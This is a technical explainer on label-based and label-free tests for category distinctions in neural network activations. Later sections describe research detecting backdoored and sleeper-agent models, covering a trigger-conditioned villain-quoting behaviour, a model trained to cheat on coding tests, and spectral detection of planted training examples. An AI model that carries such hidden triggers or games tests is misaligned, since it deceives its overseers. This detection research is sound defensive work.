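Like the linear probe, subtracting averages misses the "country" feature in the puzzle network, because z averages zero both for texts that mention a country, where it is +1 or −1, and for texts that don't, where it is +3 or −3.

A kernel two-sample test can detect this kind of difference without training anything. A kernel k(x, y) is a formula for the similarity of two vectors. As *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) explains, the test compares the average similarity within each sample to the average similarity between samples:

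MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2E k(X, Y)

Here X and X′ are independent items from one category, and Y and Y′ are independent items from the other. MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If k is the ordinary dot product, MMD² is ‖δ‖². The unbiased estimate in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) leaves out the similarity of each item to itself, so with the dot product it is the same all-pairs estimate as before.

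With the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), MMD² can detect differences other than a difference in means. With σ = 2, the average similarity in the puzzle is 0.80 within the texts that mention a country, 0.51 within the others, and 0.37 between the two groups. MMD² is then 0.80 + 0.51 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.57, whereas the dot product gives zero. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The experimenter can again obtain a p-value by shuffling the labels.

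This guarantee helps less in a layer with thousands of units. With 4,096 independent units of variance 1, the squared distance between the activations for two names averages 8,192 and varies by only about 2%. Researchers usually set σ to the median distance, and the Gaussian kernel is almost a straight line over such a narrow range, so the test mostly compares means again. Real units are correlated, which makes the problem less severe, but it would still be sensible to reduce the activations to a few directions first.

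A significant result is also harder to interpret, because it could mean only that the tool names are more varied than the animal names. The test doesn't provide a single direction that one could delete from the activations.

### Comparing distances between items

Representational similarity analysis, a method from brain research, starts from the distances between individual items. With 50 animal names and 50 tool names, there are 4,950 pairs, of which 1,225 contain two animals, 1,225 contain two tools and 2,500 contain one of each. If the layer distinguishes animals from tools, the mixed pairs should usually be farther apart.

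With squared Euclidean distances, the result is again the squared mean difference. The expected squared distance is 2V_A between two animals, 2V_T between two tools, and ‖δ‖² + V_A + V_T for a mixed pair, where V_A and V_T are the total variances of the categories. Subtracting the average of the two within-category distances from the mixed distance leaves exactly ‖δ‖², without the bias. (Frequency tagging of a feedforward network also turns out to measure the mean difference.)

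Other distance measures give different results. Many studies use one minus the Pearson correlation between two vectors, which is unaffected by their overall level and scale. If every unit responded twice as strongly to animals as to tools, the distance would be zero.

The full table of distances can show details that a single average leaves out, such as birds forming a group within the animals, or tools clustering more tightly than animals. Researchers can also compare tables from layers with different numbers of units, or from a network and a brain, because each table has one row and one column per item.

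The 4,950 distances are not independent, since 99 of them involve "chisel". A permutation test therefore has to shuffle the names' labels instead of the individual distances, or it will exaggerate the evidence. Cross-validation adds more dependence because several estimates share the same data. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) derives the resulting variances and covariances.

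### Selecting units with contrasts from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find the face-selective area of a person's brain by showing the person faces and other images and looking for the places that respond more to faces. In *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks*, Lu and Wang (2025) applied this procedure to image networks, using 40 images each of faces, bodies, scenes, words, scrambled scenes and scrambled words. They counted a unit as face-selective if its activation was significantly higher for faces than for each of the other categories, in five separate t-tests at p < 0.05.

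They compared two networks with the same basic architecture. ResNet-50 had learned to classify photographs into the categories of the ImageNet collection, and CLIP had learned to match images to their captions. In the last convolutional layer, they found these proportions of selective units:

| Preferred category | ResNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.20% | 3.78% |
| Bodies | 1.80% | 2.50% |
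| Scenes | 0.81% | 5.98% |
| Words | 1.34% | 2.69% |

These figures are unlikely to be due to chance. If activations followed the same normal distribution for all six categories, only about 0.2% of units would pass the five tests for a given category.

Lu and Wang also measured how selective each unit was by dividing the difference between its average responses to preferred and other images by the sum of those averages. Although CLIP had more selective units, ResNet's scored higher in many layers. Lu and Wang don't describe using a separate set of images for this measurement, and units that passed the tests partly by luck would look more selective on the same images than on new ones.

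They attribute the differences between the networks to language learning. But the networks also learned from different images, which could matter especially for the word images, since pictures with captions may contain more printed text than ImageNet photographs.

Their claim that the scrambled images rule out simple visual explanations is also too strong. They scrambled only scenes and words, so a "face" unit might respond to round outlines or skin tones. They acknowledge that they didn't test an untrained network or remove the selective units. The study shows that some units have different average activations for these image sets. They trained no classifier but needed category labels to select the units.

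### Reading concepts from signs

Another approach that requires no training keeps little more than the sign of each dimension of an activation. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) ran the full vocabulary of each of four language models through that model, one token at a time, and stored these signs. They then chose 175 concepts, including animals, tools and emotions, and hand-picked 50 words for each.

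For each dimension, let p⁺ be the share of the concept's words with a positive sign and p⁻ the corresponding share of the rest of the vocabulary. The dimension's score is

(1 + |p⁺ − p⁻|)/2

and the method keeps dimensions that score at least 0.75. For example, a dimension that is positive for 80% of animal words and 30% of other tokens would just qualify. The method rates a new token by the fraction of these dimensions in which it has the expected sign.

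This method is closely related to subtraction. If we replace every activation with +1 or −1, the mean difference in a dimension is 2(p⁺ − p⁻), so the score is one half plus a quarter of the difference's absolute value. The method keeps the dimensions with large differences and gives each one vote.

The best single dimension for a concept had an average AUC between 0.85 and 0.88. The best of several thousand dimensions will score above 0.5 by chance for any list of words, so Nalagatla and colleagues repeated the search with 100 random lists of 50 words. In these searches, 95% of the best scores fell below about 0.63 to 0.65, depending on the model. Combining the selected dimensions gave average AUCs above 0.998. In a separate comparison on Gemma 3-4B that held out some of the words for testing, the average AUC was 0.990 over 153 concepts.

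The contrast with the whole vocabulary is easy because the vocabulary includes word fragments and punctuation. Between related concepts, such as animals and foods, the average AUC was 0.977. The signs in the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into its initial vector, already gave AUCs of at least 0.995. The model's layers may only pass along what this table contains, so the result doesn't show that they compute the categories.

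An earlier version of Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* reported an AUC of 0.9997 for a trained probe and 0.9814 for the signs, and concluded that training adds very little. But small differences in AUC can be important near the maximum. The signs rank about 1.9% of pairs wrongly, roughly 60 times the probe's 0.03%.

The 175 concepts still depend on labels, since someone had to pick the 50 words for each. The 2026 paper also groups tokens with similar signs without using labels, but that is a different task.

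### What does the difference vector mean?

The mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of items. If the tool names are longer than the animal names, d is partly a direction for word length. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes such differences more generally as mixtures of several concepts whose directions may overlap.

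Careful matching can cancel some of the unwanted parts of the difference. In one popular method, researchers give a model the same multiple-choice question twice, once followed by the answer that shows a certain behaviour and once by the other answer, and subtract the activations. They randomise which answer is labelled "(A)" so that the effect of the letters cancels out over many questions. For the animal and tool names, an experimenter could match pairs for length, frequency and number of tokens, but this removes differences only in the surface features they thought to match.

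Researchers often add a multiple of d to a model's activations while it is writing, to push its output towards a concept. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. The forum post *finding features in transformers contrastive directions* reports that three language models responded much more strongly to mean differences, such as that between English and Mandarin, than to random vectors of the same size. But a direction that is good for detection may be poor for steering. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, the mean difference and the probe detected concepts equally well, but for steering the mean difference scored 0.239 and the probe 0.098, on a scale from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894.

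Shukla (2026), in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether steering vectors match the concepts they are supposed to represent, using sparse autoencoders as the reference. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and their weights in the sum are never negative. Another language model usually labels the features based on texts in which they are active.

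Shukla reasoned that if a steering vector for "tools" represents the concept, the feature labelled "tools" should be prominent when the autoencoder breaks the vector down. Shukla tested 950 concepts with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance after correction for multiple tests. A rate of 0.4% is about 4 of the 950 concepts. Picking 20 features at random from a dictionary of 16,384, a common size, would find the right one for about 1 concept.

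The problem may lie in the steering vectors. Shukla found that the vectors obtained without gradient training aligned with some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. Most of the concepts came from the collection by Wu and colleagues. If the vectors also came from its training texts, this could be because the texts with a concept and those without it had different writers. Gradient-trained vectors had the largest effects on behaviour, although they were nearly at right angles to the matching features. So a vector can change a model's output without resembling the model's own representation of the concept, and successful steering is weak evidence for such a representation.

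However, the autoencoder may also be at fault. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) ran two vectors through the same autoencoder: a Gemma 2 2B steering vector for corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction) and a vector of zeros. Four of the five strongest features were the same for both. The strongest had an activation of 95.0 for the steering vector and 89.1 for the zeros.

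An autoencoder can misdescribe a steering vector made by subtracting average activations, because its calculations include constants suited to ordinary activation vectors. Subtraction removes the large components that all activation vectors share, so the constants dominate the result. Making the steering vector longer doesn't restore these components. The autoencoder also can't represent negative amounts, which a difference vector needs for any feature that is stronger in the category being subtracted. In this case, 51.2% of the active features were stronger for the prompts on the negative side, and the autoencoder gave them values of zero.

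Comparing the angles between the steering vector and the features would avoid the problem with the constants, but the labels would still be a weakness. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatic feature labels, which they say often describe single words and miss more abstract ideas. On the two layers of Gemma-2-2B, the feature with the matching label detected its concept with AUCs of only 0.735 and 0.755. Using labelled texts to choose the best feature from the same dictionary raised the AUCs to 0.924 and 0.911. In many cases, the feature with the matching label was not the one that best tracked the concept, and a steering vector aligned with the better feature would have failed Shukla's test.

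## Was the distinction learned, or was it already in the input?

A difference between a layer's activations for animal and tool names may come from word length or another surface feature, and an untrained network may show it too. Before calling the distinction learned, an experimenter has to show that surface features don't explain all of it and that it is weaker or absent without training. The experimenter can balance surface features between the categories, remove their effect by regression, or measure how well they alone predict the category. To test the effect of training, the experimenter repeats the analysis on a network with random weights or on an earlier version of the same network.

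### Subtracting the effect of word length

Suppose a unit's activation rises by 0.5 for every letter in a name, whatever the name means. The animal names average five letters and the tool names seven, so the unit averages 2.5 for animals and 3.5 for tools. With 50 names per category, this difference of 1.0 would almost certainly be significant in a permutation test.

To check whether length explains it, the experimenter fits the straight line that best predicts the unit's activation from the number of letters:

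predicted activation = c + b × letters

Here b is 0.5 and c is 0. The experimenter then subtracts the prediction from each activation. "Chisel" has six letters, so its activation and prediction are both 3.0 and its remainder is 0. Finally, the experimenter tests the remainders for a category difference. Every remainder is zero, so the whole difference of 1.0 disappears.

The same procedure works with several surface features at once, each with its own slope, and the experimenter repeats it for every unit in the layer. With too many features, however, much of the fit can be due to chance. Fifty features unrelated to a unit will still account for about half of its variance over 100 names. It is therefore better to fit the slopes on one set of names and subtract the predictions on another.

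A linear regression on name length also removes only the linear effects of length. Suppose all the animal names have five letters, while half the tool names have three and half have seven, so both categories average five. A unit whose activation equals the square of the length averages 25 for animals and (9 + 49)/2 = 29 for tools. The regression leaves this difference of 4 in place, even though the unit responds only to length.

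### When regression removes a real distinction

A unit might instead be unaffected by length and have an activation of 1 for tools and 0 for animals. The tool names are still two letters longer on average, so longer names tend to have higher activations and the fitted line slopes upwards. If the lengths within each category have a standard deviation of one letter, the slope is 0.25 per letter. The average prediction is then 0.5 higher for tools than for animals, and subtracting it removes half of a real category difference.

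In general, if the true category difference is α and the correlation between category and length is ρ, regression on length leaves

α(1 − ρ²)

For two equally large categories that differ by two letters on average, the result depends on how much the lengths vary within each category:

| Standard deviation within each category | ρ² | Share of the real difference that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 letters | 0.2 | 80% |
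| 1 letter | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 letters | 0.8 | 20% |

If a difference shrinks after regression, then, either the unit was responding to length or the regression has removed part of a real distinction.

The experimenter can avoid this problem by estimating the slope within each category, comparing long tool names with short ones and long animal names with short ones. For the unit that ignores length, this slope is zero and the difference of 1 remains. For the unit that counts letters, the slope is 0.5 and the difference disappears, as it should. But the two categories have to overlap in length. If every animal name had at most five letters and every tool name at least six, the comparison would depend on extending the fitted lines to lengths for which one category has no names.

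The experimenter can remove the effect of length before recording any activations by pairing names of equal length, such as "otter" with "spade" and "goat" with "rake", until both categories have the same number of names of each length. The correlation ρ between length and category is then zero, and nothing that depends only on length, even nonlinearly, can produce a category difference. However, matching leaves a smaller and less typical sample. It can also introduce a new imbalance, since many short tool names, such as "saw" and "file", are also verbs.

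### How well do surface features predict the category?

Another baseline is the best classifier the experimenter can build from surface features alone, such as word length, word frequency and letter sequences, tested on the same unseen names as the probe. If it gets 85% right and the probe gets 87%, the layer may be doing little more than passing these features along. If it gets only 55% right, these features are unlikely to explain the probe's score.

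Similar scores don't prove that the network lacks the category, because the layer could contain both the category and the surface features. To separate the two, the experimenter can look at names whose length suggests the wrong category, such as "hippopotamus" and "axe".

*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses a surface baseline to study benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. The two categories are texts the model may have seen and texts it has not. A probe might tell them apart because the model recognises the texts it has seen, or because the texts differ in topic or style.

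Braun's baseline classifier combined four kinds of information:

- the average of the text's token embeddings, before any of the model's layers had processed them
- sequences of three to five characters
- simple measures such as text length and the share of digits
- the probabilities that a separate language model assigned to the text

On WikiMIA, a collection that separates seen from unseen Wikipedia texts by date, this baseline classifier had an accuracy of about 0.855, against 0.5 for chance. High probe accuracy on WikiMIA is therefore poor evidence of memorisation. On two parts of the Pile, a large training collection whose held-out texts come from the same sources as its training texts, the classifier scored between 0.490 and 0.521. Braun also cites an earlier activation probe with an AUC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. The probe's AUC was only 0.540 and 0.519 when researchers had deliberately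 added test items to a model's training data and the seen and unseen items didn't differ in date.

Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the probe's can make a distinction appear learned when the baseline is merely weak. Braun tried this subtraction on simulated data with no contamination. The test gave a false alarm in 3% of runs when the baseline had 96 features, as many as the simulated layer had units, and in 98.8% of runs when the baseline had 1,200. A classifier with more features needs more examples to learn from, so the baseline's accuracy fell from 0.652 to 0.570, and the probe seemed to have an advantage.

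Braun's solution was to compare the layers with one another. Let P_ℓ be the probe's accuracy at layer ℓ and S the accuracy of the surface baseline. If the weights w_ℓ add up to zero, then

Σ w_ℓ(P_ℓ − S) = Σ w_ℓ P_ℓ

and the baseline drops out. But surface features can themselves be easier to read at some layers than at others. On WikiMIA, the accuracy of probes that separated two groups of unseen texts varied by up to 29.1 percentage points across layers. Braun therefore split the unseen texts into two groups that differed in a surface feature, measured how well a probe separated them at each layer, and subtracted that profile.

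In Braun's protocol, the analyst also repeats the test, as further checks, with random labels, random directions in the activations, texts matched for length, and two random halves of the unseen texts, which differ only by chance.

The strongest test used a model with 1.4 billion weights. Its developers had randomly chosen some items from a benchmark called PIQA and added them to the training data, either 7 or 50 times. Random selection does what matching can only approximate, because it balances every surface feature on average, including those nobody thought of. Braun's surface classifier accordingly scored only 0.508 to 0.515. (Nobody can assign words at random to be animals or tools, so this design isn't available for the running example.)

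Braun ran four tests, and one was significant at p = 0.0075. That test used items shown to the model 7 times, while items shown 50 times gave no significant result. The correction for surface features was also an estimate, based on a random split, and it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the permutation results it was meant to improve. When Braun included this variation in the test, p rose to 0.0745. The model may still have recognised the items, since the study was small and used linear probes. The study does show that a test that subtracts a baseline has to account for the baseline's uncertainty.

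Two of Braun's four kinds of information would be unsuitable in a baseline for the animal and tool names. A separate language model has probably learned the same categories, and the token embeddings are also learned in training. Nalagatla and colleagues found that the signs in the embedding matrix are enough to identify most concepts. Including either one in the baseline would make a learned distinction look like a surface feature.

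### The same test on an untrained network

Running the same test on a network with the same architecture but random weights shows directly what training contributed. If a probe gets 90% of unseen names right in the trained network and 60% in the untrained one, training has made the category much easier to read from the activations.

The untrained network often does better than chance because random weighted sums roughly preserve similarity, so similar images produce similar activations. If face images resemble one another more than they resemble other images, their activations will tend to as well.

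In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) looked for face-selective units in AlexNet, an image network, with random weights. They used grey images of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of objects, and controlled the brightness, contrast, size and position of what the images showed. Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer (standard deviation 63) responded significantly more to faces (p < 0.001). If each unit had been given one two-sided test at this threshold, about 22 would have been expected to favour faces by chance.

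These units also responded more strongly to new faces than to other objects, and scrambling the faces weakened the response. The units were almost absent from the first layer (0.008% of units) and most common in the last (0.58%). Baek and colleagues also found units selective for other kinds of objects. They suggest that random connections may be enough to give a young brain a basic form of face selectivity.

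Finding face-selective units in a trained network doesn't show that training produced them. Lu and Wang found larger shares of face-selective units in ResNet and CLIP, but we can't subtract the 0.58% from those shares to get the effect of training, because the networks, images and tests were different. To measure that effect, Lu and Wang would have to repeat their procedure on untrained versions of their networks.

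Comparisons with brains raise the same issue. In *On the predictive and explanative roles of deep neural networks in neuroscience*, Farahat (2025) reports that sufficiently complex image networks with random weights predict neural responses well in early visual cortex, but not in late visual cortex. If a trained network predicts early visual responses, much of its accuracy may therefore come from its architecture rather than its training.

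Language models are different because an untrained model gives each token an unrelated random vector, so "chisel" is no closer to "pliers" than to "otter". On this untrained model, a probe tested on unseen names should perform near chance, except where names share word pieces or differ in their number of tokens.

A probe can score very high on an untrained model if the same tokens appear in the probe's training and test data. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) trained probes on language models at various points in the models' training, including the start. On three groups of number tasks, the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on the untrained models. The test pairs were new, but the individual numbers also occurred in the training pairs, so the probe could learn a value for each number. The paper concludes that the scores on these tasks don't show that the model encodes the comparison between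 numbers, which would have been easy to miss without the untrained baseline.

Nalagatla and colleagues also tested their sign-based method on untrained models. The average score fell from 0.801 to 0.608 in Qwen, from 0.763 to 0.603 in Gemma and from 0.844 to 0.679 in Mistral. Of the 175 concepts, none passed their threshold in untrained Qwen or Gemma, and 11 did in untrained Mistral. They attribute the scores above 0.5 to similarities between the input embeddings, but if the embeddings were also random, animal words would not resemble one another. The method's search for the best dimensions may be a more likely explanation, because it raises scores even for random lists of words.

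One random network is a small sample, since another set of random weights might give a different score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compared the probe accuracy of BERT, an early language model, with the distribution of accuracies from 100 versions with random weights. If the trained model scores higher than all 100, the permutation formula gives p = 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper also uses a version of the test that keeps the trained token embeddings and randomises only the layers above them, to measure what the trained layers add. In a test for spatial information, the final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random versions, yet the paper describes the layers' improvement as slight. A small gain can be many standard deviations if the random networks' scores hardly differ, so researchers should also report the size of the gain.

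An experimenter who wants to know whether training produced the distinction between animal and tool names should randomise all the weights, including the embeddings, because the embeddings are also learned from the training data. They can keep the trained embeddings if they want to know whether the later layers contribute anything.

Both versions still need controls for surface features. Suppose tool names are rarer than animal names, and the network has learned in training to represent word frequency but not the category. A probe could then score 90% in the trained network and 50% in the untrained one by using frequency alone.

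### Subtracting one network from another

If a network starts as a copy of another, the experimenter can compare their activations unit by unit. This is the case in fine-tuning, where developers take a trained model, called the base model, and train it further on a smaller set of texts. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so most units keep their roles. For a name x, the change in the activation vector is

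δ(x) = h_fine-tuned(x) − h_base(x)

Two networks that started from different random weights do not share coordinates in this way. Renumbering the units in a layer and reordering the next layer's weights to match leaves the output unchanged. Unit 17 in one network might therefore correspond to unit 2,304 in the other, or to no single unit, so subtracting one network's activations from the other's would be meaningless. The experimenter can compare only scores that don't depend on the numbering, such as probe accuracy. Such scores are also safer for comparing a fully trained network with its own random starting weights, because long training can change the units' roles completely.

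To find out whether fine-tuning changed a category distinction, the experimenter averages δ(x) over the tool names and subtracts its average over the animal names. The result is the difference between the tool and animal means in the fine-tuned model minus the same difference in the base model. If a unit responds at 0.5 per letter in both models, the difference of 1.0 between its tool and animal means cancels out.

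This doesn't remove every effect of length. Suppose the difference between tools and animals grows from 1.0 to 1.6. The unit could have begun to respond to tools, or its response to length could have risen from 0.5 to 0.8 per letter. The experimenter still needs regression or names matched for length to distinguish these explanations.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) used subtraction to find out what developers had trained a model on. They studied 33 fine-tuned versions of seven language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad advice or to keep a word secret. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two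 models' middle-layer activations across the texts.

The researchers then translated the average differences into words. One method inserts the difference vector into a prompt and records which tokens the model predicts. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top predictions included "Culinary". The researchers also added the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, which made its texts resemble the fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

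However, these traces are not category distinctions. They appear on unrelated text, so at least part of the change is a constant shift that affects every input. If fine-tuning adds the same vector to the activations for animals and tools, the difference between their means stays the same. An experimenter who looked only at δ(x) for tool names might mistake this general shift for something specific to tools.

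The strength of the traces also depends on the training method. Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting to training texts that all have something in common, and mixing in unrelated texts removed most of the effect. Results from narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore overstate how easy it is to find learned distinctions in models with broader training.

### Finding the differences that remain after imitation

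Fine-tuning can change a model's activations in many harmless ways, which makes it hard to find one unusual behaviour by subtraction. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, address this by training a clean model to imitate the model under suspicion. They used about 10,000 ordinary prompts and adjusted the clean model's weights to minimise

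average over prompts of Σ_ℓ ‖h_clean,ℓ(x) − h_suspect,ℓ(x)‖²

where the sum runs over the layers. They then ran both models on other prompts and measured the differences that remained. The clean model has learned to reproduce the suspect's ordinary activations, but not those for a behaviour that never occurred in the ordinary prompts.

In one test, they trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The remaining difference was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts when prompts triggered this behaviour, and 3.7 when similar prompts didn't. A group of prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1, so an investigator who didn't know the trigger could have found its general topic.

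Every suspect model received the same 518 groups of prompts. This is a useful control because prompts that are merely unusual should produce large differences in all the models. The results were much weaker for political censorship in DeepSeek, an ordinary Chinese model, with a score of only 0.85.

The method requires a clean model and was tested only on suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The clean model can come from a different family, but this lowers typical scores from about 7–10 to 3–4, according to the researchers' online summary, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*. A large difference also doesn't show what the suspect model has learned. For a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, Haselhorst and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the cheating from that of extra training on similar prompts.

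The method is also unsuitable for common categories. If the ordinary prompts include animals and tools, the clean model will be trained to reproduce the suspect model's activations for both, and the remaining difference between the two models' activations will no longer show any distinction between animals and tools.

### How category learning changes distances

Learning a category can make its members seem more alike and members of different categories seem less alike. Psychologists call this learned categorical perception. In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate how different the two fish in each pair of drawings looked, on a scale from 1 to 9. The participants then practised sorting the fish into two invented species, with feedback after each answer, and rated the same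 pairs again.

Among the 35 people who learned the categories during training, ratings rose by 1.52 points for fish of different species and fell by 1.17 points for fish of the same species. Among those who didn't learn them, ratings rose by only about 0.45 points for different species and barely changed for the same species. Exposure alone therefore can't explain most of the effect. The learners may have based their ratings partly on what they now knew, although their brain responses also changed as early as 80 to 140 milliseconds after a fish appeared.

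In a network, we can measure the distances directly. If V is the total variance within each category and δ is the true difference between the category means, the average squared distance is again 2V within a category and 2V + ‖δ‖² between categories. Suppose V is 50 and ‖δ‖² is 10 before training, so the two averages are 100 and 110. If training lowers V to 30 and raises ‖δ‖² to 60, members of each category move closer together, the categories move apart, and the averages become 60 and 120. The ratio of the averages rises from 1.1 to 2, whereas doubling all the activations would leave it unchanged.

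Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, explain why training on a classification task should have this effect. They imagine a series of inputs x that changes gradually from one category to another. Let F_cat(x) measure how quickly the probability of the category changes at x, and F_code(x) how strongly the activations respond to a small change in x. For a large number of noisy units, the cost of imperfect coding is approximately

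½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

where p(x) is how often each input occurs. Near the boundary between the categories, a small change in the input can change the answer, so F_cat is large. Deep inside a category it is small.

Suppose two inputs are equally common, one near the boundary with F_cat = 4 and one inside a category with F_cat = 1, and the network has a total sensitivity of 3 to divide between them. If each input gets 1.5, the ratios of F_cat to sensitivity add up to 4/1.5 + 1/1.5 = 3.33. If the input near the boundary gets 2 and the other gets 1, they add up to 4/2 + 1/1 = 3, which is the lowest possible sum. The network therefore does best if it stretches distances near the boundary and compresses them elsewhere.

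To test the prediction, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal created a series of images that gradually turned a handwritten 4 into a 9. They measured the distance between the activations for neighbouring images in a network with two hidden layers. Before training, the distances were roughly the same along the whole series. After the network learned to classify digits, the distances had a clear peak where its classification changed from 4 to 9, and the effect was stronger in the deeper layer.

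A similar experiment with cats and dogs included changes within a category, from one dog to another or one cat to another. In the last hidden layer of the trained network, only changes between cats and dogs produced large distances. In the first layers, the largest distance occurred where a tongue appeared, a big change in the image that has little to do with the category.

Words can't be morphed, because no series of names leads from "otter" to "chisel". But Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal also used a measure that would work for words. It compares the distances between items of the same category with the distances between items of different categories, and takes the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 80% of the same-category pairs but only 30% of the different-category pairs lie below some distance, and the gap is no larger at any other distance, the score is 0.5.

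With random weights, VGG16, a large image network, scored about the same on this measure at every layer. In the trained network, the first layers scored about the same as in the untrained one, and the score then rose with depth. Training had therefore strengthened the distinction mainly in the later layers.

These networks were trained on images with category labels, and their output layers had to separate the categories. The theory gives less reason to expect the same pattern in a language model. To predict the next token, a language model has to distinguish a chisel from a rake as well as a tool from an animal. Training could therefore increase the distances within each category too, and a learned distinction might appear without any compression.

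## Can a distinction be found without category labels?

An experimenter can find a distinction without category labels if it is among the largest sources of variation in the activations, but still needs labels or other outside information to identify it. The tests described so far start from names already sorted into animals and tools, so they can only confirm distinctions that researchers thought to look for. Without labels, the experimenter can look for a direction with unusually high variance, cluster the activations, or fit a readout to pairs of contradictory answers.

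### How two clusters stretch a cloud of activations

Suppose the experimenter subtracts the overall average from a layer's activation vectors. Half of the vectors then scatter around a point μ and the other half around −μ. Within each cluster, every unit varies independently with variance σ². Along any direction u of length 1, the variance of the whole cloud is

σ² + (μ·u)²

The second term is zero in directions perpendicular to μ and reaches its maximum, ‖μ‖², along μ, so the cloud is longest along the line between the two clusters.

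An experimenter who doesn't know μ can find this line from the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together. The matrix's eigenvectors are the principal directions of the cloud, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them. The separation between the two clusters raises one eigenvalue from σ² to σ² + ‖μ‖² and leaves the others at σ². Principal component analysis (PCA) computes these directions and orders them by variance.

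Researchers call methods based on eigenvalues "spectral" after the eigenvalue spectrum, which shows how much the activations vary in each direction. Presenting the names in a different order would not change this spectrum. It therefore differs from a frequency spectrum, which depends on order because it shows how strongly a signal repeats at each rate, over time or over token positions in a text.

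### How far apart do the clusters have to be?

With a limited number of names, chance also stretches the cloud. Take n = 1,024 names, d = 4,096 units and σ = 1. If there are no clusters, the true variance is 1 in every direction, yet the largest eigenvalue in the sample will be about

σ²(1 + √(d/n))² = (1 + 2)² = 9

because PCA searches thousands of dimensions for the direction in which these particular names happen to vary most. The clusters produce a visible eigenvalue only if

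‖μ‖² > σ²√(d/n)

which is 2 in this example. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the change at this point the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) gives formulas for both sides of the threshold, which yield these values:

| ‖μ‖² | True variance along μ | Largest eigenvalue in the sample | Cosine between the top direction and μ |
|---|---|---|---|
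| 1 | 2 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 10.0 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 9 | 13.5 | 0.79 |

At the threshold, the variance along μ is three times the variance in any other direction, but PCA's top direction is unrelated to μ. At ‖μ‖² = 4, new names in the two categories would average about +1.22 and −1.22 along PCA's top direction, with a standard deviation of 1, so a cut-off at zero would sort about 89% of them correctly.

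*Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (Banks, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proves that no method can reliably detect two equal clusters below the threshold if the numbers of items and dimensions are large and μ could point in any direction. The limit is less strict if the experimenter knows that only a few units respond to the category. For a related model, the paper shows that detection below the eigenvalue threshold is possible in principle when at most about 5% of the coordinates carry the signal, although it may take an impractical amount of computation.

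Labels make the task much easier. With 512 names in each category, the unbiased estimate of the squared mean difference has a standard deviation of √(2d) × 4σ²/n, or about 0.35, when there is no true difference. The true mean difference is 2μ, so its squared length is 4‖μ‖². For this to be three standard deviations above zero, ‖μ‖² has to be

3σ²√(2d)/n ≈ 0.27

instead of 2. To detect such a small separation without labels, the experimenter would need about 58,000 names. Collecting more names also helps the labelled test more. With 100 times as many, its threshold falls by a factor of 100, but the threshold without labels falls only by a factor of 10.

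These calculations assume equal, independent variation in every unit, which real layers don't have. Their units are correlated for many reasons, so some eigenvalues will usually exceed the limit for pure noise. A large eigenvalue also doesn't prove that there are two clusters. In the standard example in *Mathematics of Data Science*, a normally distributed signal varies along one line, producing a single cloud with the same covariance matrix as two clusters. If a layer represents word length, for instance, the names could form one long cloud from short to long. To test for two clusters, the experimenter can find the direction using some of the names, project the others onto it, and check whether they form two groups.

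### Finding planted training examples

An early practical use of this idea was to find training examples that an attacker had planted. The attacker might add a grey pixel to some pictures of planes and label them "bird". A network trained on these pictures classifies ordinary planes correctly but labels a plane "bird" if the picture has the pixel. This is called a backdoor. The network outputs "bird" for both the planted planes and the real birds, but its activations may differ between them.

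Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for the planted pictures in the top principal direction. If they make up a share ε of a class, and Δ is the difference between their average activation vector and that of the genuine pictures, they add

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

to the variance along Δ. For two equal clusters, this is again ‖μ‖². A small group stretches the cloud much less, so it has to be farther away. Tran and colleagues proved that the top direction separates the two groups almost completely if

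‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

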